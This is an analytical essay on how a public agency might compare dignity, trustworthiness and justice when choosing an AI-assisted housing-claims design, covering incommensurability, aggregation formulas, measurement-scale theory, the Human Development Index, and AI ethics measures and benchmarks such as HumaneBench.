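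Of the three values in AI policy, dignity suits the constitutive argument best. An agency that asks how much money would justify a false accusation already thinks of the family as something with a price, even if it decides the price is too high. But Raz's version of the argument is too weak for dignity. Raz does not think people who choose money over companionship act against reason. A manager who falsely accused five families to save money, however, would be acting wrongly, not just choosing another kind of life. To explain why, the agency still needs the constraint against treating people as mere tools.

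The argument applies to only some senses of trustworthiness. An engineer who compares the cost of 1,000 more test recordings with the evidence they would provide is doing the job properly. But someone who works out each time whether keeping a promise is worth it lacks the commitment that makes a person trustworthy. The argument also applies only partly to justice. A judge who weighs a bribe against a verdict is unjust, but judges have to weigh people's claims against each other to do their job.

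### Experiments on taboo trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues published experiments in 2000 on how people react to comparisons of this kind. In one, participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator. Some read that he could either spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or use the money for other hospital needs. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against money. Others read that there was one liver for two sick boys, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off because both sides involve a sacred value. The researchers also varied which option Robert chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought, which made eight versions of the story.

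In the taboo version, participants had a lower opinion of Robert if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved Johnny in the end. In the tragic version, taking a long time improved their opinion of him.

People who react like this rank Johnny's life so far above the money that they see Robert's hesitation as a fault, so they are not treating the two as incomparable. This agrees with Raz's observation that people judge one another by the comparisons they are willing to make, but it does not show that the comparisons are impossible or wrong. A hospital could use $1 million to treat other patients, some of whom might otherwise die, which would make the same decision a tragic trade-off. The phrase "other hospital needs" makes those patients easy to overlook. The agency would probably cause the same anger if it said that hearings cost too much, and less anger if it explained that hearings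 keep other families waiting for a home, even if the budget were identical.

A refusal to trade can therefore express a strict priority, a constraint on action, loyalty to a group or dislike of how someone framed the question. To find out whether two options are incommensurable, the agency would have to apply the small-improvement test.

### Does choosing show that people have a scale?

Some people think the worry about comparison is unnecessary because officials choose between hearings, speed and cost every day, so they must already have a scale, even if they can't describe it. For example, an agency that would pay £200,000 but not £300,000 to prevent one expected false accusation seems to have an exchange rate somewhere between those amounts.

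But people can choose without ranking their options. Broome points out that reason requires people to do what they believe they ought to do, but does not forbid them to do things they have no such belief about. Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not decide between two piles of hay, was no more rational for failing to choose. The agency can choose B because hearings are a good reason to choose it and A is not better, without believing that B is better than A.

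The £200,000 decision also reveals a general rate only if the agency would decide similar cases the same way, but next month it may turn down a check that costs £150,000. Even a steady rate would describe only how the agency behaves. Chang similarly argues that the sum someone would accept to give up a gorgeous sunset or an act of kindness need not represent its value.

A stronger argument for full comparability comes from language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that it is a logical fact about every comparative that either X is at least as good as Y or Y is at least as good as X. If so, options cannot be on a par or incomparable, and permissible orderings cannot disagree in a way that makes options incommensurable. Vagueness is still possible, because every way of making the comparative precise ranks the options. The argument would show only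 that A and B are ranked in the thin sense that one of the three usual relations holds between them, and the agency might still be unable to say which.

### Permitted steps to a worse position

The most serious practical objection to gaps in a ranking is that they can lead someone to a loss. Suppose the agency runs B+, a version of B with shorter waits, and that A is incommensurable with both B+ and B. In spring the agency switches from B+ to A, which seems permissible because B+ is not better than A. In autumn it switches from A to B, which seems permissible because A is not better than B. It has ended up with B when it could have kept the better B+. If it then pays a fee to return to B+, it is back where it began with less money, and could do the same again.

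Nien-hê Hsieh replies that the values at stake often count against switching. A career goes well only if a person stays with it for some time, and an agency that changed its system every six months would serve claimants badly under any design. Chang replies that committing to A creates a reason to keep it. Broome agrees that commitments can do this, but observes that people often drift into a choice without committing to it. He had earlier replied that people tend to carry out their intentions, and that it is irrational to drop one without thinking. This is only weak protection against switching, since the agency may reconsider and change its mind.

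Broome now believes that vagueness explains the mistake best. By any precise standard for comparing the designs, one of the switches was wrong. If B+ is better than A by that standard, the switch in spring was wrong. If it isn't, A is at least as good as B+ and therefore better than B, so the switch in autumn was wrong. The agency therefore definitely made a mistake, even if there is no answer to which switch it was.

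Believers in parity or incomparability can also avoid this loss. The agency could adopt a rule never to accept a design that is worse than one it has given up. To follow it, officials need to remember that they once had B+ and know that it is better than B, but they don't have to rank A against either. The rule needs an exception for new information, since A may turn out so badly that even B would be an improvement.

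Caspar Hare introduced another puzzle, about risk, in 2010. Suppose the agency will toss a coin to choose its system. The first plan gives A+ on heads and B+ on tails. The second gives B on heads and A on tails. The first plan seems better, because it gives the same chance of each design, in an improved version. But if a small improvement does not settle the choice between A and B, then A+ is not better than B and B+ is not better than A, so however the coin lands, the first plan's result is not better than the second's. Hare would choose the first plan, but philosophers still disagree about whether there is a reason to.

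Someone with a complete ranking who reasons by expected value would choose the first plan without hesitation, and would avoid the loss from switching as long as the ranking stayed the same. But the agency could get both advantages from an arbitrary ranking, for instance by tossing a coin once and treating A as better than B from then on. The advantages therefore give the agency a reason to adopt a ranking, but no evidence that either design is actually better.

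## What happens when the three values are combined into one score?

The simplest way for the agency to get a complete ranking is to give each design a number and choose the design with the highest. Engineers routinely do this and call it scalarisation. In an example from Wang, a self-driving car picks the path with the lowest score, which is a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims the result is a defensible ethical judgement.

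Suppose a panel scores the agency's three designs from 0 to 10 on each value. Trustworthiness here means warranted reliance, so the panel does not count dignity and justice twice. The dignity score records how respectfully a design treats claimants.

| Design | Trustworthiness | Dignity | Justice | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (software and audits) | 9 | 3 | 8 | 6.67 | 6.00 | 3 |
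| B (caseworkers) | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6.33 | 6.21 | 5 |
| C (a mixture) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6 |

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the three scores divided by three, and the geometric mean is the cube root of their product. Design A scores highest on the arithmetic mean, B on the geometric mean and C on the minimum. Even if the panel agreed on all nine scores, the choice of design would still depend on the formula.

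### How far one value can make up for another

With an arithmetic mean, a point of one value always makes up for a point of another. A design that scored 10, 0 and 10 would have the same mean as A, even though it showed claimants no respect. Economists call things that trade at a constant rate perfect substitutes.

With a geometric mean, the rate depends on a design's starting scores. Making up for a small loss of dignity takes a gain in trustworthiness t/d times as large, where t is the design's trustworthiness score and d its dignity score. This ratio is 3 for A and about 0.6 for B. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, call this imperfect substitutability and note that the geometric mean penalises uneven scores. If any score is zero, higher scores on the other values can't compensate, so the design with 10, 0 and 10 has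 a geometric mean of 0.

If the combined score is the lowest of the three scores, high scores on the other values can't make up for a low one. But raising those other scores doesn't raise the combined score either, so a design with 10, 10 and 6 would only tie with C, although it is better on two values and no worse on the third.

These formulas are points on a single range. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, treats the two means as limiting cases of a function that economists use to set how easily one thing can replace another. For three equally weighted scores it is

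M = ((tᵖ + dᵖ + jᵖ)/3)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit, M approaches the minimum. With the panel's scores, A ranks first if p is above about 0.36, B if p is between about −2 and 0.36, and C if p is below about −2. The agency would have to choose p by deciding how much a strong score should make up for a weak one.

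### Which comparisons survive a change of scale?

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its members debated for seven years without agreeing, mainly because they had different ideas of what measurement was. The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed a solution in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which classified scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing the information they record.

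On an ordinal scale, any change that keeps the order is harmless. The two kinds of cardinal scale are what Stevens called interval scales and ratio scales. One may change both the unit and the zero of an interval scale, such as Fahrenheit, but only the unit of a ratio scale, such as length.

This gives a test for conclusions as well as scales. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers*, call a statement meaningful if no permitted change of scale affects whether it is true. The claim that one Fahrenheit temperature is twice another fails this test. When a statement involves several scales, changing each scale independently must not affect whether the statement is true.

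The agency can apply the test by changing only the dignity scores:

| Change to the dignity scores | Scales that permit it | Best arithmetic mean | Best geometric mean | Best minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | A | B | C |
| Double them | Ordinal, interval, ratio | B | B | A and C tie |
| Add 10 | Ordinal, interval | A | A | A |
| Turn 3 into 1 and 8 into 9, keep 6 | Ordinal | B | B | C |

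In the last row, the panel still ranks B highest for treating people with respect, then C, then A. But A's arithmetic mean has dropped to 6.00 and B's has risen to 6.67. If the panel meant its numbers only as a ranking, nothing about the designs has changed, and A won the first time only because of which numbers were used to label the ranks.

Better scales help some formulas more than others. Roberts and colleagues point out that people can meaningfully compare arithmetic means of measurements on one interval scale, such as the average temperatures of two cities. But the agency is averaging across three scales with separate units, and doubling the unit of one is enough to change the winner. The geometric mean avoids this problem, because doubling the dignity scores doubles every design's product and leaves the order unchanged. However, it needs a true zero on every scale, and if the agency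 adds 10 to the dignity scores, A wins. The minimum doesn't need units, but it assumes that a 6 for dignity corresponds to a 6 for justice.

The same problem arises with real measurements. Welsch uses figures for the Netherlands, where between 1980 and 1985 sulphur dioxide pollution fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare while phosphorus pollution rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean fell from 258 to 255, so the environment seems to have improved. But scientists can also express the phosphorus as the amount of nitrogen that would do the same damage, which is ten times as much. The mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls whichever unit is used.

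Many index makers try to avoid the problem by rescaling every measure so that the worst case scores 0 and the best scores the maximum. Welsch objects that new data can move both ends of the scale. If the agency rescales its scores this way, A averages 6.67 and B averages 3.33. Adding a hopeless design with original scores of 0, 5 and 0 widens the ranges for trustworthiness and justice, so each original point on either counts for less. A's average stays at 6.67 but B's rises to 7.69, so B now wins. Fixed reference points would prevent this, though Welsch thinks choosing them is always somewhat arbitrary.

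Not everyone accepts that scale types should decide which calculations are allowed. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people still use the categories without answering criticisms that date back to when Stevens proposed them. Stevens himself admitted that averaging ordinal data often "leads to fruitful results", and added that the error depends on how unequal the steps are. Considering the size of the error seems the right approach for the agency. Slightly uneven steps on the dignity scale would hardly matter if A had led by four points, but they could matter when its lead was a third of a point.

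### Weights are exchange rates

In a weighted sum, the score is w₁t + w₂d + w₃j, where t, d and j are the scores for trustworthiness, dignity and justice. One point of dignity then makes up for w₂/w₁ points of trustworthiness. With weights of 50% for trustworthiness, 30% for dignity and 20% for justice, it makes up for 0.6 of a point. If the agency doubles the numbers on its dignity scale, it has to halve dignity's weight to keep the same trade-off. People can therefore learn little from "dignity counts for 30%" until they know what moves a design from 3 to 4 on the dignity scale. Adding the three scores without weights is also a choice of weights, because it treats them as equal.

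Scientists can sometimes find the rate for converting one quantity into another. A kiloton of phosphorus over-fertilises water and soil about as much as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so an index of this damage can add the two at that rate without controversy. No similar experiment would show how much dignity a point of trustworthiness is worth. Wang thinks that often no precise set of weights is correct, and that it would be wrong to insist on weighting efficiency and fairness exactly 50:50.

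Small differences in weight can determine which design scores higher. If trustworthiness and justice have equal weights, A scores higher than B whenever dignity has less than 37.5% of the total weight. A panel choosing between 35% and 40% for dignity is therefore also choosing between A and B.

Design C cannot win a weighted sum, whatever the weights are. Its total is always 6. It beats B only if trustworthiness weighs more than twice as much as dignity, but under any such weights A scores more than 6. An official who likes C because it has no serious weakness cannot express that reason by adjusting the weights.

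Mixing the other designs shows why. If the agency assigned 30% of claimants to A at random and the rest to B, the average scores would be 6.2, 6.5 and 6.6, all higher than C's. But the claimants assigned to A would still get the treatment that scored 3 for dignity. Anyone who doubts that dignity can be added up across people has a good reason to reject that average, and therefore the weighted sum.

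### The price of a year of life in the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index is an example of a single score that hides an exchange rate between the things it combines. The United Nations Development Programme introduced the index in 1990 to combine life expectancy, education and income per person into one number for each country. In 2010 the programme replaced the arithmetic mean with a geometric mean because it no longer wanted to treat the three as perfect substitutes.

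The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, used the new formula to calculate how much extra income per person would keep the Human Development Index unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year (*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, 2011).

| Country | Income that offsets one year of life expectancy | Share of average income |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $0.51 a year | Under 0.3% |
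| Liberia | $5.51 a year | 1.7% |
| Richest countries | About $9,000 a year | About 10% |

If a policy in Zimbabwe raised average income by 52 cents a year and shortened lives by a year, the country's human development score would go up. In that score, a year of life was worth over 17,000 times as much in the richest country as in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times as high.

The algebra shows where such a low figure comes from. The index first converts life expectancy and the logarithm of income into scores between 0 and 1. Let y be a country's income and L its life expectancy, and let y₀ and L₀ be the levels that score 0. Under the geometric mean, the value of a year of life is

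y × ln(y/y₀) / (L − L₀)

As income falls towards y₀, the logarithm approaches zero, and so does the value of a year of life. Zimbabwe's income was only just above this lower bound. An arithmetic mean of the same scores would make a year of life worth the same share of income everywhere. Changing to the geometric mean multiplies that value by the income score divided by the life-expectancy score, so it lowers the value in any country that scores worse on income than on life expectancy. This fits Ravallion's finding that the change lowered the value in all but eight of 169 countries.

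Francisco Rodriguez, who defended the index, replied that these trade-offs were irrelevant and that it was even "incorrect" to calculate them. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this hard to reconcile with Rodriguez's agreement that the old index was deficient because its trade-offs were constant. Ravallion is right, because a formula can contain an exchange rate that nobody intended. Governments do use this index when they make policy, although an index can be used only to describe countries.

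The agency should check a formula's results as well as its rates, because a formula whose rates look right can still produce results that look wrong. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, adds that the new formula gives extra schooling a value many times its economic return, and proposes a different index. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that indices of the kind Ravallion prefers have more sensible trade-offs but produce less sensible rankings of countries.

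The case also shows that a geometric mean may fail to protect dignity, because it is most sensitive to whichever score is lowest. If the agency's software were very unreliable, scoring 1 for trustworthiness and 9 for dignity, a small gain in trustworthiness would make up for a loss of dignity nine times as large. The less trustworthy the software, the more dignity the agency could give up for the same gain in trustworthiness without lowering the combined score.

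### Rankings that no score can represent

Every formula so far assumes completeness, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher than the other. No choice of weights or formula can therefore reproduce the official's judgements in the small-improvement test.

Even a complete ranking may have no score that represents it. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that a ranking that gives lexical priority to a continuous quantity has no numerical representation. Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* gives a short proof, which applies to the agency as follows. Suppose dignity can take any value between 0 and 10, every design is either fast or slow, and speed matters only when two designs are equal on dignity. Assume some score u represents this ranking.

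1. At each level of dignity, the fast design scores more than the slow one, so there is a gap between their scores.
2. At a higher level of dignity, even the slow design scores more than the fast design at the lower level. The gaps for different levels therefore never overlap.
3. Every gap contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of whole numbers. Since the gaps don't overlap, each level of dignity has its own rational number.
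4. Mathematicians can list all the rational numbers in a sequence, but they cannot list all the levels of dignity between 0 and 10, because there are too many. So there are not enough rational numbers to go round, and u cannot exist.

The difficulty disappears if dignity is measured in steps. If dignity and speed both take whole-number scores from 0 to 10, then 11 × dignity + speed gives the right order, because one step of dignity always outweighs the whole range of speed. If the panel scores dignity to one decimal place, a weight of 101 is enough, and two decimal places require 1,001. The weight must grow without limit as the measurements get finer. A yes-or-no judgement about dignity has only two levels, so an agency could put it ahead of a continuous measure of speed and still have a single score.

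Debreu's result is therefore not an objection to putting dignity first. Software can sort designs by dignity and then by speed without adding the two scores together. In practice, measurement error is a bigger worry, since a difference of 0.01 in a rough dignity score would override any difference in speed.

### Using several scoring functions

In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann studied utility theory without completeness, the assumption that a person can rank any two options. He showed that, under certain conditions, a single function can still always give the better of two options a higher number, although a higher number no longer guarantees that an option is better. Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that choosing the option with the highest number is safe, in the sense that no available option is better. But the function also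 ranks options that the person does not rank, and the numbers alone are not enough to identify which comparisons it has added.

The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this in 2004 with a set of functions. X is at least as good as Y if and only if every function in the set gives X a number at least as high as Y's. Their theorem is about lotteries, for which each function gives an expected value, but the idea also works for the agency's three designs.

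Suppose officials agree that dignity should have between 25% and 50% of the weight, with the rest split equally between trustworthiness and justice, and that nothing narrows the range further. The totals change linearly with the weight, so checking them at 25% and 50% is enough.

| Weight on dignity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.13 | 6.13 | 6.00 |
| 50% | 5.75 | 6.75 | 6.00 |

B scores more than C at both ends of the weight range, so B is better than C. A scores more than B at one end and less at the other, so A and B are incommensurable, and so are A and C. The small-improvement test also gives the right result, because raising A's trustworthiness from 9 to 9.3 improves A at every weight but does not make it better than B. A larger improvement, such as raising A's dignity score above 5, would make A better than B.

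If the agency had used only the 25% weight, it would have chosen A. That choice is permissible, but the single total would have made A look better than B, a ranking the officials' own views do not support.

A set of functions is harder to use than a single one, and Evren describes two problems with optimising one function at a time. First, a tie can lead someone to choose the worse option. If the officials extended the range down to 20%, B and C would tie at that weight with 6.00 each, and B would lead at every other weight in the range. B would still be the better design, but an official choosing between them who looked only at the 20% weight might pick C. Second, an option that no other option beats may not come first under any of the functions. C would be such an option if the officials allowed every possible weighting. Evren shows that, for certain rankings, this second problem disappears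 when people can also choose lotteries over the options. C would then be beaten, because the 30:70 mixture of A and B scores higher on every value.

The officials also need to agree on the range. Whether it should end at exactly 25% is no easier to settle than whether 37.5% is the right weight. But a range requires less agreement than a single number, and officials can see which comparisons depend on where it ends. Using a range also leaves open whether A and B are on a par, incomparable, or have no definite ranking because "better" is vague, since the table is consistent with all three accounts.

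### What the Pareto set leaves out

The agency can avoid weights by rejecting a design only if another is better on at least one value and no worse on the others. The remaining designs are Pareto-optimal and form the Pareto set, which includes A, B and C. To find this set, the agency only needs to know how the designs rank on each value, so none of the changes to the dignity scale affects the result.

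But the set can be very large. If the scores on different values are unrelated and ties are rare, the chance that one of two designs beats the other on all three values is one in four. With seven values, the number of requirements in the EU guidelines, the chance is one in 64.

Removing the clearly worse options can still help. Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues examined how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers across a wider area gives the sickest patients a more equal chance, but it takes longer and costs more. The researchers used American transplant records to simulate hundreds of policies, and compared them on deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and the severity of patients' illness. They identified the policies that were worse than another in some way and better in none, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

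But we learn little about how two options compare from knowing that both are in the Pareto-optimal set. The agency would keep design D, which drops every hearing to save a minute, alongside B because D is faster, even though the choice between them is easy. Wang's main point is that the set also can't be used to distinguish equal options from incommensurable ones. The shopper's two baskets of apples and oranges are both Pareto-optimal whether the shopper is indifferent between them or has no preference but isn't indifferent either. AI agents built to optimise may therefore be unable to detect when a choice is hard.

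The same is true of A and C. Both score exactly 6.00, so an official who trusts the geometric mean thinks they are equally good and would choose A+ over C without hesitating. A colleague who finds A and C incommensurable would see no reason to prefer A+ to C. The two officials' Pareto sets would match each other both before and after the improvement.

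## What do existing measures of these values capture?

Computing researchers have proposed hundreds of ways to measure ethical values in AI systems. Nearly half concern fairness, and far fewer concern dignity. Measures of trust mostly record what users think or do, which may have little to do with whether a system deserves their trust.

### What researchers have measured

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed measures of 11 ethical principles. They searched two large collections of computing research for peer-reviewed papers from January 2017 to August 2023, followed references back to 2011 and asked three experts for suggestions. They stopped collecting papers in February 2024. They read 593 papers in full, and the 257 that met their criteria contained 791 measures.

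| Principle | Measures | What most of them assess |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | The model or its output (87.5%) |
| Transparency | 167 | The model or its output (67.7%) |
| Privacy | 112 | The input data (63.4%) |
| Trust | 84 | Users' interaction with the output (96.4%) |
| Seven others, including dignity | 79 | Users' interaction with the output (62.0%) |

Some measures count under more than one principle, so the counts for each principle add up to more than 791. All the dignity measures concern users' interaction with the output. The seven smaller principles have only 49 measures of that kind in total, so dignity has at most 49, and some of those 49 fall under solidarity and autonomy.

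Neither justice nor trustworthiness is among the 11 principles in *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used "justice" as a search term for fairness, and the principle nearest to trustworthiness is trust.

A developer who compares a fairness score with a dignity score is also usually comparing different kinds of evidence. Researchers can usually calculate a fairness measure from a model's decisions without asking anyone affected, but every dignity measure depends on what users report or do.

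Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) came with a criterion for judging the result. Without one, a developer who learns that a system scores 0.7 cannot tell whether that score is acceptable. Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model, to harm that users later experienced.

The database search only included papers up to August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched, so the review missed most research on chatbots. The review also covered only computing research, and social scientists may have better measures of trust and dignity.

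### Trust questionnaires

A measure has construct validity to the degree that it captures the concept it stands for. A bathroom scale measures weight precisely but is a poor measure of health. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this idea to AI in 2021. According to Rismani and colleagues, they showed that, with common fairness metrics, a concept is often confused with one particular way of measuring it. Two simple checks are whether a measure leaves out an important part of the concept and whether unrelated factors affect it.

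In a typical trust questionnaire, people rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "I can rely on this system", and the average of their answers measures their attitude. Suppose design A wrongly rejects 3% of valid housing claims, and claimants rate their trust in it at 4.8 out of 7. The agency then rewrites the decision letters in a warmer tone, and the rating rises to 5.5, although the software still wrongly rejects 3% of valid claims. The questionnaire may have measured trust perfectly, but it has failed the second check as a measure of trustworthiness.

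Watching what people do doesn't solve the problem. Some researchers record an acceptance rate, the share of a system's suggestions that people follow. Suppose 90 of every 100 suggestions from the agency's software are correct. Caseworkers in one office follow exactly those 90, while caseworkers in another follow 80 of them and all ten wrong ones. Both offices have an acceptance rate of 90%, but only the first relies on the software when it should. Rismani and colleagues list acceptance rates among the measures of a system's influence on users, where a high rate can be a sign of over-reliance. Developers could therefore report the same 90% as good news about trust or as a warning.

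A better measure would subtract the share of wrong suggestions that people follow from the share of correct suggestions they follow. The first office then scores 100 points (100% minus 0%) and the second scores about −11 (89% minus 100%). But both offices use the same software, so even this measure describes the caseworkers rather than the software. To judge whether the software is trustworthy, the agency needs the software's error rates and good evidence for them, such as the audits under design A.

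Questionnaires are still useful. If trust falls sharply in one neighbourhood, the agency should find out why, even when its error rates look fine. About 17% of the measures in the review depend on users' perceptions. Rismani and colleagues consider it inappropriate to optimise for such measures when designing safe AI, but warn that anyone who ignores them may overlook harm.

### Group parity

Most of the measures that have a criterion concern fairness, and the criterion is often parity between groups or individuals. Exact parity is seldom achievable, so practitioners use rules of thumb. One is that the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group.

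Suppose the agency approves 95% of claims from people on salaries and 90% of claims from people with irregular incomes. The second rate is about 95% of the first, so the agency passes easily. But it rejects 5% of salaried claims and 10% of irregular ones, so people with irregular incomes are twice as likely to be turned down. Whether the same decisions look fair depends on whether the agency compares approval rates or rejection rates.

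The rule also leaves out what each person is due. If the agency approved claims by lottery, it would have parity on average, but it would give homes to people who don't need them and turn away people who do. The rule doesn't account for waiting times or whether a claimant can appeal. Other metrics compare error rates or the reliability of predictions, but software generally cannot satisfy all of them when the groups' base rates differ.

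A parity metric is more useful for flagging possible injustice. If the agency finds that irregular earners face twice as many rejections, it has good reason to check whether the rejected claims were really invalid. But the gap alone doesn't establish an injustice, and there can be injustice without a gap.

### Scales of felt respect

Researchers who measure dignity usually ask people how a system made them feel. Rismani and colleagues describe dehumanisation scales, on which people report whether they felt objectified or less than fully human. Paul Formosa and colleagues used such a scale in a 2022 study of how people see medical decisions by humans and by AI. *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics* (Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues, 2025) cites similar scales, including a five-item survey of felt respect developed for the global South.

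At most, these scales measure whether others respect a person's dignity, and they do this through that person's feelings. None of them measures dignity as a status, which is the same for everyone. Because they rely on feelings, they can miss disrespect. A claimant with advanced dementia may not notice that staff are mocking them. If a manager accuses a family of fraud as a test and colleagues withdraw the accusation before the letter goes out, the family feels nothing, although the manager has still used them merely to run a test. The scales can also record disrespect where there was none, since a claimant may feel humiliated by a polite and correct refusal.

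Lamberton and colleagues ask researchers to say whether they are measuring what designers do to convey respect or what users experience. They note that the two can differ. For example, a company might copy a respectful feature from one country to another, where customers take it as a sign that nobody considered their needs. An agency also needs to know what its staff and software do to people, whatever anyone intended or felt. It can check some of this in its records, such as whether a named official spoke to each claimant before the software sent a fraud notice.

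Averages can also hide very low ratings. If 95 claimants rate the respect they received at 6 out of 7 and five rate it at 1, the average is 5.75. The average would be the same if 75 had answered 6 and 25 had answered 5. Anyone who doubts that dignity adds up across people has reason to look at the five low ratings rather than the average.

### Can more concrete values replace dignity?

Some critics would rather measure something more concrete than dignity. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) started an exchange on this in the journal *Patterns* with *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*. They point out that the EU AI Act uses the word "dignity" six times without defining it, and that writers have appealed to dignity both for and against robots that care for old people. They think the word often stands in for a more concrete concern, such as equality, autonomy or the loss of human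 contact. They don't propose abolishing the word, but they want people to use the most concrete arguments possible.

For measurement, this suggests dropping the dignity score and measuring autonomy, equality and the rest directly. Lamberton and colleagues replied that this gets the relation between the values wrong. They distinguish reflective indicators from formative ones. Reflective indicators are effects of what researchers want to measure. A fever raises the readings of two thermometers, so either can replace the other. Formative indicators are components of what researchers want to measure. Socioeconomic status, for example, is made up of income, education and occupation, which need not rise together. A retired teacher may have many years of education but a small pension, so the pension alone isn't enough to work out the teacher's social standing. Lamberton and colleagues think that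 values such as autonomy, equality and fairness make up dignity in the same way, so none of them can substitute for it.

Lamberton and colleagues are right that measuring a single component of dignity is not enough. An agency that measured only autonomy might record no loss when staff mock a claimant with dementia. But a critic could measure every component without combining them into a total. To answer that critic, Lamberton and colleagues would need two designs that match on every component but differ in how far they respect dignity. In both of their examples, a system that maximises autonomy but neglects equity and an equal but unfree society, a component is missing.

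The comparison with socioeconomic status also raises the problem of weights again. A single number for status requires a decision about how many years of education make up for a given loss of income. Lamberton and colleagues propose measuring dignity separately from its components, which would let researchers estimate the weights from survey data. If they found that a point of autonomy raises felt respect by 0.4 and a point of equality raises it by 0.2, they could predict how claimants would feel about a new design. But this would not show that the agency may give up a point of autonomy for two points of equality, because the weights describe how people feel and not what the agency owes them.

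Lamberton and colleagues also accept that affirming dignity may sometimes matter less than scientific discovery or efficiency. This is reasonable if dignity means how respected people feel, which an agency can weigh against speed and cost. But such trade-offs are incompatible with dignity as a constraint on action, so a high score on their kind of scale would not prove that the agency had kept to the constraint.

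Both sides want writers to say exactly what they mean by dignity. For someone choosing a measure, Rueda and colleagues' advice to name the specific wrong is safer. "Share of claimants accused without a chance to answer" is clearer than "dignity score". The agency should also let claimants describe wrongs that aren't on its list, since the list may be incomplete.

### Composite scores in AI benchmarks

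Since 2023, several groups have published benchmarks, or standard tests, for how AI models treat people. Building Humane Technology, a public benefit corporation, launched HumaneBench in 2025. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) lists the benchmark's eight principles, which include honesty, equity and "protecting dignity and safety". HumaneBench has 800 scenarios, including one in which a teenager asks whether to skip meals to lose weight. The developers scored the responses from −1 to 1, according to ForkLog. They tested each model with no special instructions, with instructions to follow humane principles and with instructions to ignore them.

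Without special instructions, all the models behaved acceptably on most criteria. When told to put well-being first, they improved by an average of 16%. When told to disregard it, more than two-thirds became actively harmful, and only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave acceptably. Rumage counts 15 models, while Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane?* counts 14. Developers have since released stronger models, but the result is still a reason to interpret scores cautiously, because a model's score depends heavily on its instructions.

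HumaneBench treats dignity and safety as one principle. One model might refuse with contempt to help a teenager skip meals, while another might be kind but give dangerous advice. If both got the same middling score, readers couldn't tell from it which model had been disrespectful.

Rumage doesn't give a formula for combining the eight principles. If the overall score were a plain average, a gain of 0.4 on respect for users' attention would offset a loss of 0.4 on dignity and safety. Averaging over scenarios could also hide a serious failure, since a response that encouraged the teenager to starve would hardly affect the total. For example, nine answers that score 1 and one that scores −1 average 0.8, the same as ten answers that each score 0.8.

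HumaniBench, a separate benchmark with a similar name, tests models that interpret images. *HumaniBench* (2025) mentions dignity in its motivation, among the core values of human-centred AI, but the benchmark gives dignity no score of its own. *Human-Centric Framework for Large Multimodal Models Evaluation* lists the benchmark's seven scored principles as fairness, ethics, empathy, inclusivity, reasoning, robustness and multilinguality.

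The Vector Institute, which runs the HumaniBench leaderboard, calculates a model's overall score as the mean of its scores on seven principles. A gain of one percentage point in multilinguality therefore offsets a loss of one point in fairness. One Microsoft model scores between 57.2% and 98.9% on the separate principles and 74.4% overall. Using the geometric mean instead would lower its overall score only slightly, to 73.1%, but offsetting a small loss on its weakest principle would then take a gain 1.7 times as large on its strongest.

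The Flourishing AI Benchmark scores language models on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith, but not on dignity or trustworthiness. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduced it with a test of 28 models, and Gloo (2026), the company that runs it, published a second report in June 2026. The benchmark combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, which limits how much strong results in one area can mask weak results in another. It does not prevent masking, although Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025) says it does. A model that scores 60 on everything gets the same total as one that scores 30 on health and about 67.3 on the other six dimensions.

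These benchmarks all test what models write, and none measures what happens to people afterwards. Erika Anderson, the founder of Building Humane Technology, concedes in *The measurement problem we can't ignore* that "benchmarks don't show actual human impact".

### Seismology and the case against stakeholder-designed scales

If measures leave out what people care about, one remedy is to let those people help design them. The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian did this with a British charity, whose staff and beneficiaries helped define well-being and choose the survey questions. In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge (2025) uses the history of earthquake measurement to question whether this method can produce scales with meaningful units.

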